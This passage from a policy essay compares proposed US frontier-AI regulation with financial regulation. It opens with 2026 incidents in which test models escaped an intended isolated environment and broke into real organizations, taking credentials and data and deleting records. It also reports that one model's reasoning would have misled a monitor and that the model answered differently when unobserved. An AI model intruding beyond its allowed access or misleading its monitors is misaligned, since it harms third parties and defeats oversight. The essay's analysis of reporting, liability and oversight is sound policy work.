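Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability that an outside company, Irregular, had built. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a mistake left them connected, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organizations. They obtained credentials and, in one case, several hundred rows of data from a live database. Anthropic started looking for incidents on July 23, found these three the next day, and notified the organizations on July 27. It published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

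OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

#### Who had to be told

California probably did not require a report, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The state decided that OpenAI's incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment, which is closer to a loss of control. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed a broader bill that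 he vetoed in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

SB 53's category for deceptive models might come closer. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In September, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. But it found that one model's reasoning would have misled an automated monitor into treating the real internet as a simulation, and that the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outsider would see its answers. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first judgment about whether that amounted to deception, though a regulator might want to judge for itself.

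The EU Act may not have applied either, because these tests took place before release. A test connected to the live internet arguably takes place in real-world conditions, though the Act's language is meant for planned trials. The Code of Practice is stricter because its signatories agree to manage risks during development and to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is debatable whether these breaches were serious enough to require a report. Anthropic did not mention a regulator in its July post, but it may still have told one.

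The organizations that Anthropic's models broke into may have had clearer duties than Anthropic did. Every American state requires a business to notify people when an intruder obtains certain personal information it holds about them, and European privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to report the breach to its regulator. Once Anthropic had contacted them, these organizations had to find out whether the data included personal information. Anthropic had at most a general duty under negligence law to warn people its conduct had endangered, and a court would enforce that duty only in a later lawsuit.

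#### Who could order a change

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23 on its own initiative. No American regulator had clear authority to order a halt quickly. California could seek a penalty if Anthropic had broken a promise in its safety framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to halt testing or prescribe safer methods. The FTC could seek an order by arguing that the tests were an unfair practice, but this would probably take months or years, and the agency might struggle to show that consumers were harmed. The Commerce Department could have issued another export order, although the incidents had little to do with foreign access.

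The European Commission got its enforcement powers on August 2, three days after Anthropic's announcement. It could have used them on models already on sale in Europe, but its power to restrict a model's sale does not cover what happens inside an American laboratory.

Anthropic also chose its investigator, the independent evaluation group METR. Their agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR broad access to records and staff. Outside scrutiny matters here because Anthropic's own account changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. In September it withdrew that judgment, called the models' behavior misaligned and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Almost all public information about the case still comes from Anthropic, which would be the defendant.

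#### Who would pay

The affected organizations' best claim would be negligence, against Anthropic, Irregular or both. Anthropic has written that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, which is useful evidence of carelessness. Recovering damages would be harder, because many states exclude financial losses such as the cost of investigating a break-in. One model also deleted records, which some courts might treat as property damage.

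Other claims look weaker. Product liability applies to products that a company sells, and these were internal tests. A suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have to prove intent, and the Act bars claims for negligent design. SB 53 penalties go to the state, and the law does not compensate victims. The contract between Anthropic and Irregular presumably determines how they divide any liability.

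The sums here may be small enough for Anthropic to settle quietly. The same gaps would exist in a larger accident, and a developer with less money might be unable to pay if it lost. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers to hold capital or insurance against such claims.

### The moratorium that failed

Congress came closest to an exclusion for AI in 2025. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local law regulating AI (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). Negotiators later shortened the ban to five years, limited it to states that accepted federal broadband money, and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

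Republicans tried again in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by June 2026 more states were regulating AI (ABC News, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). A bipartisan House draft that month proposed a three-year preemption (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), but no such bill had become law by early December 2026.

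Like the swaps exclusion of 2000, the moratorium would have displaced state rules without supplying federal ones. But it would have left more law in place, and AI developers would still have been subject to negligence claims, state consumer law, FTC enforcement and export controls. It also had an expiry date, which the swaps exclusion lacked. It would mainly have blocked laws written for AI, such as SB 53.

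Bullock objects that nobody can decide in advance how to divide authority over a new technology. Lawmakers took decades to work out who should regulate electricity and aviation, and Congress usually displaced specific state laws after it had decided on a federal policy. Bullock accepts that early state rules can lock in mistakes, but thinks existing state AI laws impose little burden. On this view, Congress can still sensibly remove state law without a federal replacement if it picks a narrow, well-understood category and decides that nobody should regulate it, as it did with airline fares in 1978.

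The swaps exclusion arguably passed that test, but the market then grew and changed far beyond what federal agencies had described to Congress. Lawmakers considering AI preemption would also need to ask how much the technology is likely to change while the exclusion lasts.

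## Proposals for frontier AI tested against the financial record

Congress could still make any of the three choices for frontier AI. Some people want to rely on existing law with small additions. Others want to displace state rules and leave developers mostly to private oversight. Three bills that appeared in late 2026 would create a new category, and the AI companies are promoting their own versions. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

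### Relying on existing law

Frank Easterbrook, the judge who ruled against index participations in 1989, made the classic case against special law for a new technology in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts decide many cases about horse sales, races and kicks, but Easterbrook argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would be a bad idea because students would miss the general rules of contract, property and injury that explain the cases. He thought the same was true of internet law, and that lawmakers were especially likely to make mistakes about a technology that was changing quickly.

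Much of the harm AI does fits this argument. If a chatbot defames someone, or a hiring program rejects applicants because of their race, the law already has a remedy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose licensing, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer measures that help society absorb accidents and collect better evidence about them. Under this approach, lawmakers should add rules only where the risks are new.

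The financial record gives the approach some support. The Howey test has handled unusual investments for eighty years, and registered index-linked annuities did well as securities even before the SEC gave them a suitable registration form. But in those cases the existing category already included a duty that addressed the risk. After the AI break-ins of 2026, no American regulator clearly had the right to be notified or the power to order a halt, and general principles of contract and injury law provide neither.

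Supporters of existing law can reply that Congress should add only the missing duties, and two narrow bills would do roughly that. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, report incidents and preserve records of failures, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, to track how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors, according to Rep. George Whitesides's office.

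Finance has tried something like a kill switch. In 2010 the SEC required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that would block erroneous orders. Two years later, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm about $460 million. Knight's controls failed to stop the orders, and the SEC later fined the firm $12 million. Requiring a kill switch does little unless someone regularly tests it. An AI developer also cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

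### Displacing state law

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for all of them. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised one federal bill for offering uniform standards instead of fifty different ones. The worry about state rules is reasonable, because state securities rules shut many Americans out of the peer-to-peer lending market.

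Preemption without a federal standard goes much further, and the swaps exclusion is the obvious warning against it. Supporters of preemption can answer that general law would still apply to AI and that Congress could set an expiry date, but lawmakers tend to extend such dates once an industry depends on them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a compromise that OpenAI offered on June 2, 2026. Congress would copy recent state laws, including those of California and New York, into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". The proposal would also strengthen CAISI. It avoids the basic error of 2000 because similar federal rules would replace the state ones.

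It would also have frozen those rules too early. Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below California's reporting threshold. If Congress had already copied California's definition and barred the states from going further, California could not have closed the gap, even though OpenAI wanted a stronger law by August. A federal agency with power to update the definitions could have closed it, so a preemptive law should at least give an agency that power.

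In June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption in a House draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft would have covered developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to Roll Call. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock liked its federal framework but thought the preemption made the draft harmful on balance. Its July successor, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the preemption to three functions, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

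In a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, a coalition that included Common Cause and Consumer Reports asked the Senate to make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed and to have the government, not the companies, set the standards. By December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. State regulation has sometimes been useful when federal regulators were absent. New York was the first to propose regulating credit default swaps after AIG's rescue, and its BitLicense kept FTX out of the state.

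### Private certification in exchange for immunity

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a more careful exclusion in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Nobody could sue a certified developer over harm others caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful.

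If a criminal used a certified model to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, who would probably have no money or be impossible to find, but could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. In return, an outside body would have checked the developer's safeguards in advance, which a lawsuit cannot do. Ball's supporters would add that the hospital might well lose a negligence case anyway, because a court could hold the criminal solely responsible. The immunity would not cover the July incidents, in which the developers' own tests went wrong.

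The bargain resembles the one for indexed annuities, which escape securities law only if sellers meet other standards. But private bodies would compete for developers' business, and a developer could pick the most lenient. In the same way, companies that sold mortgage securities before 2008 chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

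Under Ball's plan, the government could revoke a lenient certifier's license. That would work for frequent, visible failures such as data leaks, but badly for rare disasters, because lenient and strict certifiers look the same until a disaster happens. A similar California bill stalled in 2025.

### Three bills for a new category

In December 2026 the main federal proposals were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The table follows their comparison.

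| | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE (draft) | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Binding, set by the government | A license for each advanced model |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | No release without approval |
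| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

SAFE was the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, because Obernolte, who led the July version of FRONTIER, had not joined the revised one.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which would close the largest gap in California's law. Its safety standard is weaker. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers while the risk falls on everyone. A model that would earn its users $30 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion.

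MONITOR is the proposal closest to bank licensing. A license forces the developer to produce evidence while the government still has leverage. The SEC learned a lot this way from ETF applications, although ruling on them through individual orders also left rival companies on different terms. Europe's first e-money license attracted few firms, but frontier developers are rich enough that the cost of a license would matter less to them.

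SAFE deals most directly with the new risks. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the organizations that AI models broke into in 2026 would have had a much better claim. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much the developer puts into building them, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would let the agency ban fully automated AI research. In the financial cases, rules aimed at the actual danger did better than general disclosure, which counts in SAFE's favor.

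The sponsors of SAFE present it as adaptable. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, 2026) describes a federal floor with civil penalties and targeted emergency authority. Two practical difficulties remain. CAISI would need real independence, yet the White House had recently been asking CAISI staff for informal reports. The Institute for Security and Technology also objects to OpenAI's similar plan for a stronger CAISI, arguing that the necessary evaluation methods do not yet exist. Without reliable measurements, a government could hardly enforce a limit on the growth of a model's abilities.

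An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, mainly addressed the government's lack of information about AI. It would have set up compulsory federal testing, partly to give Congress data for later rules, and the program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Compulsory testing avoids a weakness of financial sandboxes, where regulators learn only about firms that volunteer.

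#### When the rules would start

Most of SAFE would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Experience in financial regulation suggests 18 months is optimistic. The first swap dealers registered more than two years after Dodd-Frank passed, and federal agencies missed the GENIUS Act's deadline for final rules.

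FRONTIER's July text gives the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, a deadline it would probably also miss. But large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor within a year of the law's passage, whether or not the regulator has finished. This safeguard is useful because an agency's delay does less harm when the statute itself sets basic duties.

### What should trigger the rules

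FRONTIER's July text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure as in California and New York. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $140 million.

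With a training-compute threshold, a developer knows before training whether the law will apply, and a regulator can check the reported figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. They can do this without agreeing on what "dangerous" means.

But the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a worse measure of what the model can do. Suppose better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after, so equally capable models would soon fall outside the law. An early example was V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It came close to the leading models of the time on many tests, though its final training run used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

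FRONTIER's wording also leaves gaps. It counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model. It does not clearly count the computing a large model uses to write training material for a small one, or the computing thousands of copies use while working together. On a literal reading, a university that downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it slightly might count as a frontier developer, because the original run is included.

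#### Spending

Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Entity-based regulation places duties on a firm because of what it is or spends, rather than on each product it makes. The law might cover any company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses unreleased models. Bank examiners already work this way, looking at the whole bank and not just its latest type of loan.

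FRONTIER's July text combines the two methods. Any developer past the computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers, which had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, have more duties. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must undergo outside assessments. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said this would reach only a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

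Requiring both revenue and spending is a mistake. A laboratory that raised $12 billion, spent it all on research and sold nothing would escape the duties for large and very large developers, even if it were using a powerful model to build a stronger one. A company with customers would face heavier rules than one working in secret. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test.

A spending threshold can also end up at the wrong level. After the 2008 crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter federal rules. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve attributed the failure partly to the lighter treatment of banks that size.

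#### Capability

The most logical trigger would be a model's capabilities, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. But somebody has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. Testers can miss abilities that a skilled user would find, and a developer has a reason not to look hard. FRONTIER leaves much of this to the developer, whose own framework must set the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

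Each trigger has a flaw already seen in the definition of a financial product. The first e-money directive was tied to the technology of its day, and so is a computing threshold, which describes how companies built the most capable models in the early 2020s. The swap definition was based on effects and worded broadly enough to cover football games. A legal test of whether a model "could contribute to serious harm" would be similarly broad and might cover ordinary office software.

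A better design uses a spending or computing threshold only to decide which companies must test, and the test results to decide what duties follow. If the threshold wrongly includes a harmless company, that company has to do some testing but doesn't have to apply for a license. The regulator should also be able to raise or lower the threshold. FRONTIER's July text requires the regulator to consider improvements in efficiency, which are often a reason to lower a computing threshold, but only allows it to raise the threshold.

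### A FINRA for AI

American stockbrokers partly police themselves, although Jacobs said in announcing SAFE that "no industry gets to police itself." They do so through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization funded by more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Almost all brokers who deal with the public must join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves its rules and reviews its decisions. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed a similar body for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favors the idea.

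An industry-funded body is attractive because it could hire experts at salaries a government agency cannot pay and could revise its tests every few months. A federal agency would keep the final say over blocking a model.

The Cato Institute thinks the arrangement would change over time. In the 1930s SEC chairman William O. Douglas described government power over the exchanges as a shotgun kept behind the door, ready but preferably unused. Failures of self-regulation later came to light, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private bodies' rules and discipline.

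Cato also raises a constitutional problem. Congress cannot simply give coercive power to a private group, so a body able to keep a company's model off the market would need close government supervision, with appeals and formal procedures. These requirements would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case.

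Cato instead proposes specialized private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. An evaluator for hacking could answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and only the government could punish a company or stop a release.

Separating technical work from coercion is sensible. Dividing frontier AI by subject is less sensible, because one model can write malware and answer questions about viruses, so its developer would face several regulators at once. No agency is the obvious regulator for loss of control. Single-stock futures show how long two regulators can take to agree on one number. Competing evaluators could also repeat the problem of the rating agencies, although Cato relies on the common minimum to prevent it.

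The number of firms is a greater difficulty. FINRA can expel a broker without much effect on the market, and its other members benefit from the expulsion because fraud at one firm damages trust in all of them. The White House accord covers six companies. In a body that small, each member would pay a large share of the budget, and expelling one might remove a sixth of the industry. FINRA and its predecessor also failed to discover Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud despite regularly examining his brokerage, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. Supporters could reply that a handful of firms are easier to watch than 3,000, but that is a reason for the government to watch them itself.

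### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most ambitious industry plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

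David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Capture means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. A large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators, while a new rival may not be able to.

The financial record gives some support to this charge. A freeze on new leveraged ETFs protected the companies that already had exemptions, and Loanio appeared to be closing within days of the SEC's order against Prosper. Anthropic also damaged its own case in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

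But companies sometimes ask for rules that let rivals in. Britain's largest peer-to-peer platforms requested regulation in 2011, and eight years later the market had 68 platforms. The details of a rule are a better guide to whom it favors than its sponsor's motives. A waiting period mostly burdens whichever company has the strongest model, and a spending threshold of $1 billion or more would not apply to most start-ups. Sacks's complaint fits the leaked October draft better than the November plan.

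Capture may take a milder form, in which lawmakers adopt whatever the industry already does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills stalled. The closest financial parallel is the SEC's 2010 money market fund reforms, which the industry had largely suggested.

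### Where the comparison with finance fails

Most financial losses are recoverable. The government lent AIG a large sum and eventually made a profit, and regulators corrected most of their mistakes after the damage was done. A release of a dangerous pathogen, or a capable model that nobody could shut down, might cause irreparable harm. That possibility supports a special regime with power to act before harm occurs, even if it delays useful products. This argument depends on how probable such a disaster is, which nobody can estimate from past cases.

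Frontier AI also changes much faster than finance. Congress passed the swaps exclusion almost eight years before AIG's rescue, while Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the restriction 18 days later. This speed is a reason to avoid detailed statutory definitions and laws that need years of rulemaking before they work. It favors broad duties on companies, a regulator that can revise technical tests, and using existing powers in the meantime.

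There are so few frontier developers that the government could place examiners in every one, as federal supervisors do at the largest banks. This makes entity-based regulation more practical for them than it was for thousands of swap users. Having so few companies also makes the regulator more dependent on them, since they employ most of the experts and would probably hire the regulator's best staff.

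Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy and modify it. A regulator can freeze a bank's assets or stop a fund from selling shares, but it cannot recall a downloaded model. This strengthens the case for testing powerful models before their weights become public, but weakens the case for strict rules on American companies alone, because users can avoid an American safeguard by downloading a foreign model that lacks it. Any sensible policy therefore has to include defense, such as better security at hospitals and power companies, whatever Congress does about developers.

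In finance, market prices can also give warning of trouble. Everyone can see when an ETF trades far below the value of its holdings, and buyers of credit default swaps could see the cost of protection rise before a borrower failed. No market price shows that a model has become better at deceiving its testers. That evidence has to come from incident reports, outside tests and access to internal records, so even lawmakers who want no other new rules have a reason to make reporting compulsory. Premiums for compulsory insurance might eventually provide a rough price signal, but insurers would be guessing at first because they have no claims history for disasters caused by frontier AI.
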